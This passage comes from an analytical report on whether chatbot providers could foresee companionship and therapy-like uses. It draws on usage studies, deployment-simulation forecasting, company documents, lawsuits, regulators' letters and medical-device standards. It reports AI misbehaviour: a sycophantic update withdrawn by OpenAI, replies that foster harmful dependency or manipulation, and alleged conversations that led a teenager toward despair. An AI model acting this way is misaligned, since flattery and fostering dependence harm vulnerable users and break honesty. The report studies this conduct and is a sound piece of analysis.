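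Few of these people were looking for an artificial friend, as 71.5% of all participants had never used a companion chatbot. The researchers created the engaging voice largely by adding a short instruction to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to show empathy. They assigned the voice at random, so its design probably caused the extra small talk. This is direct evidence that the personality a provider chooses can make one kind of personal use more common, and that the provider can find this out before launch.

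Small talk isn't necessarily companionship, though, because someone who has to talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day and has nothing to ask may well chat about the weather. More than 60% of those recruited didn't finish, so the results may also be missing people who would have got bored with the chatbot. The trial shows that personal conversation can arise without a prompt, but it can't be used to predict what share of ordinary customers would seek companionship.

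The experiment also helps explain why ChatGPT's logs showed more emotional use in voice conversations than in text. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, text produced the most emotional content and self-disclosure. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional engagement tend to choose voice.

### Replaying conversations with the previous model

A provider replacing an existing model can make better predictions by using the old model's conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take a random point in a real conversation, remove everything after the user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the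 company has begun to use this method in its safety reviews before release.

The method estimates the rate of the use and the chance of a bad response together, rather than as separate terms of the formula. It is much more realistic than a set of invented prompts, but it assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations to check their forecasts against what happened after several GPT-5 models were released. They compared the replay method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse prompts that have caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay method predicted the direction correctly in 12, and the Challenging Prompts tests in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay method was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates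 would continue.

One of its worst forecasts was for emotional reliance, which the researchers define as replies that encourage harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation. They forecast 10.6 such replies per 100,000, slightly below the previous model's 12.6. The actual rate was 32.1, about three times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and they expect better engineering to reduce them. Until then, a low forecast in this category shouldn't strongly reassure a provider.

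Replaying old conversations also can't reveal a use that the old product didn't support. Text conversations from before a provider introduced voice mode contain no examples of people falling asleep to the chatbot's voice. The researchers warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after such a sudden change in what a model can do.

A start-up without logs can use public conversations instead. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Public conversations are a useful starting point, but the start-up's own customers may want quite different things.

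### Limited releases

A provider can also release a product to a small group first and watch what people do. Some of GPT-4o's early testers wrote messages in which they seemed to be bonding with the model. Even a few messages like these give a company reason to look for more of them.

A small release can miss less common uses. If one customer in 1,000 would use a chatbot as a romantic partner, a trial with 2,000 typical customers has about a 14% chance of including none of them. Early testers are often enthusiasts or employees, who may behave differently from ordinary customers. A two-week trial will also miss habits that take months to develop. No published study appears to have tested how well the uses seen in a limited release predict those seen after a full launch, although large providers have the data to do so.

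### ELIZA and Replika as precedents

Every provider, even one with no users yet, can learn from experience with earlier products. In 1966, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. By the time chatbots could hold a real conversation, developers had known for decades that people might confide in them.

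Replika provides more recent and more detailed evidence. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) summarises earlier research which found that users' relationships with chatbots developed from superficial exchanges into stable emotional connections. It also cites an analysis of Replika reviews, which found that people often used the app to cope with loneliness. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) reports that when Replika suddenly stopped engaging in erotic roleplay, many users felt that their chatbot's personality had changed, and for some it was like a real breakup. Anyone launching a warm, talkative chatbot after 2023 could have learned from this that users might become attached and that an update might hurt them.

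Zhang and colleagues found that 46.8% of the Character.AI users whose main purpose was not companionship still described their relationship with the chatbot in companionship terms. This partly answers an objection that a provider of a general assistant could raise, that Replika's users had signed up for a companion. The share would probably be lower for an assistant that people mostly use for emails.

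People can also easily overrate precedents in hindsight, because they remember the ones that came true. To measure how well precedents predict new uses, someone would have to list the uses of older products before a launch and then count how many appeared in the new product. Nobody appears to have published such a test for general chatbots.

### Brainstorming by experts and language models

Brainstorming can suggest uses that have no precedent. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) recommends that organisations use a structured process to identify potential unintended uses and misuses, and adds that this may be particularly important for general-purpose models. For a homework app, a team might list who could use it, when they would use it and which features might appeal to them. Combining a 14-year-old user, late-night use and a tutor that never gets impatient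 would quickly suggest companionship as a use.

Language models can produce many more ideas. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) used a model to generate uses of facial recognition technology and classify their risk under the EU's AI Act. In user studies, 25 practitioners judged the uses realistic and rated the risk classifications as 94.5% accurate. Many of the uses were new to them.

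*Farsight* (2024) tested whether such tools improve people's own thinking. Participants listed possible harms of an email summariser, practised with a brainstorming tool and then listed harms of an article summariser. Many said they had moved from general worries to specific uses and the people affected. With a simpler written guide, the average number of harms fell by 0.14. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) warns that people may stop thinking critically if they treat a model's list as complete, and recommends using models to support human judgment rather than replace it.

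These studies measure whether ideas seem realistic or whether people think of more of them, but not whether customers later adopt the uses. This is a serious gap, because a model can easily generate 500 plausible uses for a chatbot. If companionship is number 312 on that list, the provider has identified it but has little reason to prepare for it. A list is much more useful if it also estimates how common each use will be.

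Providers could test their lists the way Williams and colleagues tested their forecasts. A provider would finalize the list and its estimates before launch, then compare them with the logs three months later. Testing a language model on past launches would be less convincing, because a model trained after 2023 probably has accounts of people befriending ChatGPT in its training data and wouldn't have to predict that use.

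### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some failures are so rare that a test of a few thousand messages won't find them, but they will still occur among the billions that a popular chatbot receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test message will produce a given bad behaviour. For most messages the probability is tiny, but for a few it is much higher. The highest probabilities grow predictably as the number of messages increases, so the researchers can extrapolate from a small sample to a much larger one. They predicted several kinds of bad behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many messages as they had tested.

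*PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour, so that developers can study it before release. No training method from earlier work beat the simple approach of generating many responses, keeping those that show the behaviour and training the model on them.

Red-teaming and user experiments improve estimates of how likely a model is to respond badly to a given kind of message, but they don't predict which messages people will send. A provider could extrapolate from 1,000 test messages to a million and still learn nothing about companionship uses if none of the 1,000 resembled what a lonely person would write.

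## Company documents, complaints and lawsuits

Whether a company should have expected a use by a certain date often depends on its own records. Marketing, policies and product features help show what the company intended its product for and what it knew. Complaints, official letters and lawsuits help show what others had told it. These records are little help in estimating how common a use is, and most of what plaintiffs allege about chatbots remains unproven.

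### Coding one chatbot's documents

A reader can code company documents much as a researcher labels conversations, noting the date, audience, exact wording and relevant use for each document or feature. The reader then records whether the company promotes the use, enables it through design, acknowledges it, disclaims it or prohibits it. Promotion is the best evidence of which uses a company wants, while acknowledgements and prohibitions are better evidence of which uses it knows about. Two people should code the documents separately, because they may interpret a term such as "self-care" differently, one as therapy and the other as skincare.

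ChatGPT is a good example because OpenAI has published so much about it. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which began the first state lawsuit against OpenAI, is a convenient guide to the company's marketing. A coder should use it to find documents and then read the originals, because Florida chose advertisements that help its case. Florida also claims personal knowledge only of public statements and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief".

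| Material | Content | Companionship use | Therapy-like use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | Florida alleges that they show ChatGPT creating self-care plans, as well as recipes and car repairs | No code | Promotes help with well-being, but not clearly therapy |
| Social media posts | Florida alleges that they present ChatGPT as an option for managing healthcare | No code | Promotes health use; mental health unclear |
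| Usage policies | Ban on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm | No code | Prohibits one dangerous use and shows that OpenAI expected it |
| Memory, from 2024 | Reuses personal details from earlier conversations | Enables | Enables |
| GPT-4o system card, August 2024 | Testers' remarks that suggested a bond with the model | Acknowledges | No code |
| Behaviour rules, October 2025 | The model should respect users' real-world relationships and notice indirect signs of suicide risk | Acknowledges | Acknowledges |
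| ChatGPT Health, January 2026 | "Not intended for diagnosis or treatment" | No code | Disclaims |

A design feature's purpose can be ambiguous, as with ChatGPT's memory. The Florida Attorney General alleges that memory lets ChatGPT simulate a "personal" connection and draws users further in. It may well do so, but it also saves a cook from repeating her allergies, so the feature alone doesn't show that OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT for companionship. An internal memo comparing how often lonely users returned with and without memory would be much stronger evidence. According to the Attorney General, OpenAI has also changed its description of the feature, from making ChatGPT "more helpful as you chat" to making responses "more relevant and personalized". A coder should keep both versions but not assume that the purpose changed with the wording.

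An opponent's summary of a company's documents needs the same caution. Florida alleges that in July 2025 OpenAI's blog promoted ChatGPT for nearly anything, but the passage it quotes is about spreadsheets, travel bookings and dinner parties. The passage is evidence that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT broadly, but not that it offered ChatGPT for emotional support.

The evidence on ChatGPT's personality is also mixed. Florida says OpenAI designed the chatbot's habit of agreeing with users, often called sycophancy, to manipulate them. Lawdragon (2026) reports that in late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update it called "overly supportive but disingenuous", about a week after releasing it. The withdrawal shows that OpenAI knew by then that a chatbot could be too agreeable, but it is also some evidence that OpenAI did not want that degree of agreement.

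A company's internal rules can reveal more than its public ones about the uses it expects. In August 2025, the Louisiana Attorney General cited internal Meta documents that allowed the company's AI assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". Meta said the passages were mistaken and removed them. Even so, a company has little reason to write rules about such roleplay unless it expects some children to try it.

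### Disclaimers that conflict with promotion

A disclaimer contradicts an advertisement only if both concern the same product and the same use. OpenAI's statement about diagnosis and treatment applies to ChatGPT Health, while the advertisements that Florida describes are for ChatGPT. A self-care plan that helps a tired parent get to bed earlier does not conflict with the statement. But if the plan gives someone with panic attacks exercises to stop them, the advertisement promotes something close to treatment, and the disclaimer would not be decisive under either European or American law.

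The documents conflict more clearly on age. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over and requires those under 18 to have a parent's permission. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that plaintiffs point to age ratings of both 12+ and 13+ for the app. A 12+ rating presents the app as suitable for 12-year-olds, whom OpenAI's terms exclude. Florida also alleges that OpenAI has no means of verifying users' ages. If so, the permission rule shows whom OpenAI wanted as users but is weak evidence of whom it should have expected.

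### What a company's own study proves

A company's published study of emotional use of its model is among the strongest evidence that the company knew about that use. To produce the study, its staff had to define the use, build a way to find it and look at the results. The company can't easily dispute its own findings, and it must have known about the use by the publication date.

A company's study of how people use its chatbot proves less about harm than about use. If the study finds that a few people use the chatbot for companionship and seem happier afterwards, the company knows about that use but has little reason to expect dependence. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates provide more evidence of harm because they measure signs of unhealthy attachment.

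If a company publishes such a study, plaintiffs can quote it, which adds to the disincentive that the FDA's rule on intended use already creates. Keeping the study secret offers limited protection because an opponent can usually demand it during a lawsuit. A company that fears what the research would show therefore has more reason to avoid doing it than to withhold the results.

American evidence law already deals with a similar problem for safety improvements. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use an improvement made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making improvements. No equally general rule protects publishing research. Lawmakers could provide that a published study can't prove by itself that a company intended a use, but still let plaintiffs use the study to prove that the company knew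 about it.

### What a single complaint can establish

Suppose a provider with 100 million users receives 20 complaints about emotional dependence. There are about 200 dependent users if one in ten complains, and about 200,000 if one in 10,000 does. The complaints can't show which estimate is closer, and a rise in complaints may only mean that a lawsuit has been in the news.

A single complaint can still establish when a company had notice of a use, even if some details are wrong, as long as it describes the use clearly enough and reaches someone whose job is to deal with it. A parent who writes that her son talks to a chatbot all night and has stopped seeing his friends may be wrong about the cause, but the company now has a reason to find out whether other teenagers do the same. Support messages and in-app reports probably contain the earliest warnings, but outsiders rarely see them.

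Public incident databases are the next best source. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news, and groups those about the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds events by scanning news articles automatically. Before a launch, a provider could search both for incidents involving products like its own, and an entry's date shows when it became publicly available. But because both databases rely largely on news coverage, they are much more likely to include a death than a thousand people losing touch with their friends. A lawsuit about an incident already in the database is not counted as a second incident.

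Lawsuits are also a poor source for how common a use is. Florida alleges that about half of users have turned to AI for "psychological support" in the past year. The survey it cites, by Rousmaniere and colleagues, covered only people with ongoing mental health conditions who already used language models, so it can't support a claim about users in general. Florida also repeats the 72% figure for teenagers' use of AI companions, which depended on a very broad definition of a companion.

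### A timeline of notice, 2024 to 2026

The early lawsuits concerned Character.AI, where companionship was a predictable use because the product consists of characters to talk to. The lawsuits are mainly useful as evidence of what other providers could foresee. After October 2024, the provider of a general assistant could read a detailed allegation that a teenager had become attached to a chatbot and died.

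Official letters are especially useful because they name their recipients. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*, 2025). In December, a coalition wrote again about sycophantic and delusional outputs. California Insider quotes OpenAI as saying it was reviewing the letter and shared their concerns, so OpenAI can't dispute that it received the letter.

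| Date | Event | What it gave notice of |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sues Character.AI and Google | Alleged attachment of a teenager to a companion chatbot |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Alleged harm to other young users |
| March 2025 | OpenAI and MIT publish their studies of emotional use | Emotional use of a general assistant by some adults |
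| Late April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an overly agreeable update | Problems with ChatGPT's personality |
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to twelve companies | Sexual and romantic conversations with children; alleged encouragement of suicide |
| 26 August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, 16, sue OpenAI over his death | Alleged harm to a teenager who confided in a general assistant |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to provide information | Official concern about chatbots that act as companions |
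| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its estimates of attachment and crisis | The company's own knowledge of both |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s | A competitor's decision to restrict the use |
| 9 December 2025 | Attorneys general write to 13 companies | Sycophantic and delusional outputs |
| 8 January 2026 | Kentucky sues Character.AI | The first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot |
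| 1 June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | The first state lawsuit against OpenAI |
| 12 June 2026 | New York subpoenas OpenAI on behalf of 42 states | Official questions about engagement, health data, minors and older users |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states and four individuals sue OpenAI | Further alleged harm to teenagers and adults |

A letter gives a provider notice only of what the sender described. The August 2025 letter was mainly about children and sexual content, so it gave little warning that an adult might use ChatGPT in place of a therapist. Providers can also learn from a competitor's response. The Kentucky Attorney General quotes Character.AI's decision to "remove" open-ended chats for under-18s, but adds that young users could still reach other features that Kentucky considers harmful. Other providers could infer from the decision that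 a company with years of experience in AI companionship no longer wanted to offer it to children through open-ended chats.

There is less evidence of therapy-like use. Most suits are about suicide, delusions or dependence, and the plaintiffs often treat the chatbot's counselling as part of the events rather than as a separate use. One exception is a suit covered by CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

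These documents can also help a defendant. In one letter to AI companies, published by the Iowa Attorney General, the attorneys general describe harmful conversations with children as "far more graphic than any of us would have imagined". OpenAI could quote this to argue that the scale and severity of the problem surprised officials too. That argument wouldn't answer the more basic claim that a careful company would have expected children to confide in a chatbot.

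### How the suits plead foreseeability

The eight states that sued in October 2026 are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so the complaints are closer to one account of the facts than to eight independent ones.

The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, alleging that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they argue the risks were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people about how well it tested for them. In these suits, foreseeability mostly supports the claim that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading when it made them.

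According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states try to show what OpenAI knew by pointing to whistleblowers and other internal critics who had raised concerns, and to sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as signs that OpenAI was trying to build dependency. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports Arizona's allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage long conversations, including with minors. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general described ChatGPT as pretending to be a "fake friend".

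The whistleblowers' warnings could be the best of this evidence, if they were specific. A memo warning that teenagers were treating ChatGPT as a confidant would directly prove that OpenAI had notice of companionship use, but a general complaint that it was rushing its releases would not. The states' foreseeability argument also covers AI agents that hacked other companies, and evidence that OpenAI expected one of these dangers doesn't show that it expected the other.

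Private plaintiffs have to connect a foreseeable use to one person's injury. Tech Justice Law (2026), whose lawyers represent several of them, describes a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If the transcripts confirm that ChatGPT introduced the subject, OpenAI would struggle to blame an unusual use, because a provider can test how often its model turns an ordinary conversation towards despair. If he raised it himself, the case depends more on whether OpenAI should have expected teenagers to ask ChatGPT such questions and on how the chatbot replied.

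NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* describes a suit in which the plaintiff, Chesterton, alleges that she began using ChatGPT in 2023 for work such as building a database and drafting advertisements, and came to rely on it in a way that harmed her. Her lawyer blames "clear and knowing designs" in OpenAI's products. The allegation matters for general assistants because she started with uses that OpenAI advertises. If her account is accurate, a provider can't tell from people's reasons for signing up which of them will become emotionally dependent. Interview studies had already described people moving between practical and emotional conversation, so this kind of change is easier to foresee than her particular injury.

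### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI answers the states by pointing to parental controls, break reminders and protections for different ages, including ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced in August 2026. Fortune notes that the allegations may all concern events before that launch. New safeguards could reduce future harm, but they don't show what OpenAI expected before it built them.

The company also told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. Both figures could be true even if a small group of teenagers were seriously dependent on it. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it. If 2% of teenagers spent five hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

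These figures are also evidence of what OpenAI knew. Its published usage data exclude users who said they were under 18, but the company could hardly have given averages for teenagers without measuring their use. A plaintiff could reasonably ask what share of teenagers' conversations were emotional and when OpenAI first calculated that share.

OpenAI raised foreseeability more directly in the Raine case. Adam Raine's parents are suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that the harm may have resulted from "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI also relied on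 its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

Defendants often list every possible defence in an answer to avoid losing the right to raise one later. The "and/or" leaves OpenAI free to drop the claim that the use was unforeseeable. Dropping it would be sensible, because the company's ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm shows that it expected some people to try. The ban may still support the argument that Raine's use was unauthorised.

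OpenAI's main factual claim, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), is that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he described risk factors going back years before he used it. This could help OpenAI show that it took care or that ChatGPT didn't cause his death, but it too counts against the company on foreseeability, because OpenAI had prepared its chatbot to respond to users in crisis.

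By the time Raine died in April 2025, the remarks of GPT-4o's testers, the first Character.AI lawsuits and OpenAI's study with MIT were public. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that nobody could have expected a teenager to confide in ChatGPT. It may do better to argue that something specific about how he used it was unforeseeable. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. The full transcripts should show how the conversations developed and when ChatGPT gave the wrong response.

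In another case, a widow is suing over a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But a provider may be unable to know a particular user's plans in advance and still be able to expect that some users will plan violence, and prepare its chatbot for them. The same applies to lonely or suicidal users.

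### What courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a provider should have foreseen that people would use a general assistant for companionship or something like therapy. The rulings so far concern earlier stages of the cases.

The best-known ruling came in the first Character.AI suit in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let wrongful death and several other claims continue. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway let the mother try to prove her case but did not decide what Character.AI should have expected. Conway also declined, at that stage, to accept that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Futurism quotes her finding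 that the companies "fail to articulate" why words strung together by a language model are speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no jury will decide it.

In April 2026, another federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt a suit over two deaths that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. The ruling has no bearing on foreseeability because, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the dispute was about whether similar cases in state court would resolve all the claims.

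A San Francisco court is handling many of the private suits together, and Bernard and Hendrix count nine state courts that will consider similar claims by attorneys general. These courts could disagree, or settlements could end the cases before any court decides the question. Even a settlement might make internal documents public, and those documents would probably reveal more about what OpenAI expected than its formal answers to the complaints do.

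### What regulators have asked for

Regulators can demand such documents without waiting for a trial. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to study an industry without first alleging that anyone broke the law.

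The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. It also asked what they tell users and parents about a chatbot's intended audience and risks, and how they enforce age limits. Truthful answers would cover most of what a reader needs to know about foreseeability, including whether and when each company had tested for emotional dependence.

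The FTC doesn't appear to have published a report from the study by early December 2026. Such a delay isn't unusual, since the agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its staff report until September 2024. In the meantime, the orders gave all seven companies notice of the agency's concern, but outsiders can't use the companies' answers as evidence of what they knew.

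As well as requesting information, the attorneys general sent a letter in December 2025 calling for clear policies on delusional and overly agreeable chatbot behaviour, more safety testing, recall procedures, and the separation of safety decisions from revenue decisions. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that they wanted companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026.

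The June 2026 subpoena is more useful as a source of evidence. It demands records on OpenAI's advertising, its methods of keeping users engaged, its handling of health data, its treatment of minors and older people, and sycophancy (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" (Fortune, 2026). The states don't appear to have published the records. If they do, ordinary customer complaints and staff's replies may be the most valuable for showing what OpenAI knew and when.

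## When the evidence makes a use reasonably foreseeable

No European or American law discussed above sets a percentage of users or messages at which a use becomes foreseeable. Judges, regulators and providers have to decide whether 1.9% of messages, one lawsuit or a thousand forum posts is enough. Medical device makers have faced the same problem for longer, and their standards contain the most developed tests.

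### Readily predictable human behaviour

*Medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019), the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". This covers both laypeople and professionals, and the misuse can be deliberate or accidental. The preamble to the AI Act uses the same phrase, so the standard is a sensible guide even for a chatbot that isn't a medical device.

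Whether a use is reasonably foreseeable depends on what people are likely to do with a product, not on what the product can do. For example, a chatbot can recite the periodic table backwards in Latin, but nothing we know about people suggests that many will want this.

*Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021) is non-binding guidance from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for people who write product standards. It recommends looking at past use of the same or similar products, information about accidents, and common human behaviour, including that of vulnerable people. For a new chatbot, that means starting with how people have used Replika and ELIZA. The guidance leaves out most uses that the user knows to be unlawful. This exclusion suits household appliances better than AI, since the EU now bans some image generators because of unlawful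 output that their providers should have foreseen. The exclusion doesn't affect companionship or the use of a chatbot as a substitute for therapy, since both are lawful.

The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, finds no clear line between predictable and unpredictable misuse, but suggests that a misuse is reasonably foreseeable after it has happened once. The institute considers it foreseeable that a patient will share a single-use lancet with relatives when taking blood samples, but unforeseeable that a surgeon will use a disposable scalpel made for general surgery in experimental operations on tiny nerves.

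The single-occurrence rule may work for lancets, but it fails for ChatGPT because, at 2.5 billion messages a day, a request that makes up one in 10 billion messages will appear about every four days. A more sensible rule would treat one known case as enough if it reveals a motive that other users share. Families, for example, will go on sharing lancets because it is cheap and convenient. The Johner Institute also warns manufacturers not to confuse a use they failed to anticipate with one that nobody could have foreseen.

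### Use error and abnormal use

A companion standard, IEC's *Medical devices* (IEC 62366-1, 2020), covers the safety of a device's user interface. It defines normal use as use that follows the instructions or, for a device without instructions, generally accepted practice. Normal use includes use errors, such as pressing the wrong button. Abnormal use is a deliberate act or omission, such as sabotage or deliberately ignoring safety information, that violates normal use and that the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control through the user interface.

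Chatbots come with few instructions, so normal use depends mostly on accepted practice, and confiding in a chatbot is now arguably common enough to qualify. A man who talks to one every night for company isn't making an error, because the chatbot responds as he expects. But if he writes that he has taken too many pills and assumes that the chatbot has called an ambulance, he is making a use error because he misunderstands what the product does. The provider could reduce this risk by having the chatbot state plainly that it can't call for help.

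A user who asks a chatbot for treatment, knowing that the terms forbid it, is deliberately breaking the rules. But this isn't abnormal use if the provider can still reasonably control the risk through the interface, which includes the chatbot's replies. The provider can train the chatbot to respond more safely or to suggest a professional. Someone who spends an evening disabling the chatbot's safety behaviour is much closer to abnormal use. Even then, under IEC 62366-1, the manufacturer should consider controls outside the interface, which for a chatbot could include suspending the account.

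According to Medtec China's *Why human factors terminology needs updating*, the FDA defines abnormal use more narrowly, as abuse or sabotage, which is unlikely to cover someone looking for help with panic attacks. A use can also be abnormal under IEC 62366-1 but foreseeable under ISO 14971, in which case the manufacturer has to manage its risks.

### Four possible thresholds

A regulator that wanted a more definite threshold than "readily predictable" could base it on the share of use, the number of people, the severity of harm or what the public already knows.

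A threshold based on share, such as 1% of conversations, would direct a provider's attention to the most common uses of its product, and the same rule could apply to large and small companies. But a use's share falls when other uses grow faster. Suppose 1 million of a chatbot's 50 million weekly conversations are for companionship. If programmers start using it and the total rises to 500 million, the companionship share drops from 2% to 0.2%, even though the same people are still having those conversations. Classifier errors and the choice of unit could also easily move a use above or below the threshold.

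Counting people avoids the first problem, because someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot is no better off when millions of others use it for emails. But a fixed threshold works poorly for both very large and very small services. For a chatbot with 800 million weekly users, a threshold of 10,000 people is about 0.001% of users, a rate far too low for surveys or classifiers to measure reliably. A start-up with 2,000 users, most of them lonely, would never reach the threshold.

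Severity matters because a rare use can still deserve attention if it can kill someone. ISO 14971 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and American negligence law has a similar idea. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, quote Judge Learned Hand's formula from a 1947 case, under which a defendant may be liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

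where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of injury and L is the size of the loss. As an invented example, suppose therapy-like use of a chatbot leads to 20 serious injuries a year, each valued at $1 million, and safer replies about medication would prevent half of them. The provider should make the change if it costs less than $10 million a year, including the cost to users whose harmless conversations it interrupts. If the use led to only one such injury every ten years, the limit would be $50,000.

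Severity, however, is a seriously flawed test of foreseeability, because people can imagine a fatal ending to almost any use. A request for a mushroom recipe, for example, could end in a poisoning. Hand's formula helps determine whether a precaution was worth taking, but it requires an estimate of P, the probability of harm, which a provider won't have if it has never looked for evidence.

Public knowledge can be dated, is available to every provider and doesn't depend on a provider's willingness to search its own logs. As a threshold, it misses uses that people keep private and covers nearly every other use, because someone online has probably described it. A threshold based only on the provider's own knowledge would be worse. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) describes a proposal by the EU's Council, made during the AI Act negotiations, that would have exempted providers of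 general-purpose AI from the high-risk duties if they excluded all high-risk uses in good faith and had no reason to believe that anyone might misuse the system. A company could have met the second condition more easily by not investigating.

Knowledge is still the best basis for the test, if it is specific enough and includes what the provider could have found out. A use is reasonably foreseeable if, by the date in question, evidence from the product, its design or similar products gave a careful provider reason to expect people to keep using it that way. The share of use and the number of people then help estimate P. Severity helps determine how thoroughly the provider should investigate and how much it should spend on prevention.

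### Companionship, therapy substitution and a voice for bees

A usable standard must exclude some uses. Suppose a company launches a general assistant in December 2026, and one beekeeper has tried calming bees by playing an older chatbot's synthetic voice into their hive, but has told nobody. This case is a good test of whether a standard excludes enough.

| | Companionship use | Therapy substitution | Calming bees |
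|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | Under 0.5% of Claude conversations in 2025, including roleplay | Unknown; therapy-like conversations give an upper limit | Too small to measure |
| Number of people | About 4% of American adults, or roughly 10 million | Unknown; 16% of American adults sought mental health information or advice from AI in a year | One |
| Severity | Probably none for many users; dependence for some | Can include death | Usually a few stings |
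| Public knowledge | Reports about chatbots going back decades | Forum posts since 2023, surveys and lawsuits | None |
| Reasonably foreseeable | Yes | Yes | No |

A threshold of 1% of usage would exclude companionship on Anthropic's figures, although few uses of chatbots have a longer history. This is a strong reason not to rely on usage shares to decide whether a use is reasonably foreseeable.

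The evidence that people use chatbots in place of therapy is less direct, but what people told KFF about the cost and availability of care gives a provider reason to expect that some do. The provider can prepare for therapy-like conversations without knowing the exact percentage, because its chatbot should respond safely to someone in crisis whether or not that person also has a therapist.

Families in parts of Europe used to "tell the bees" about deaths and marriages in the household. A lawyer could cite this custom as evidence that people have talked to bees, but it would hardly have led a product team to expect someone to put a chatbot in a hive. If the beekeeper reported his experiment to the provider, repetition would become foreseeable, but P × L would be so small that the provider would need to do little more than record the report. A threshold based on severity alone would have included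 this use from the start, because a sting can kill someone with an allergy.

### The objection that every use is foreseeable

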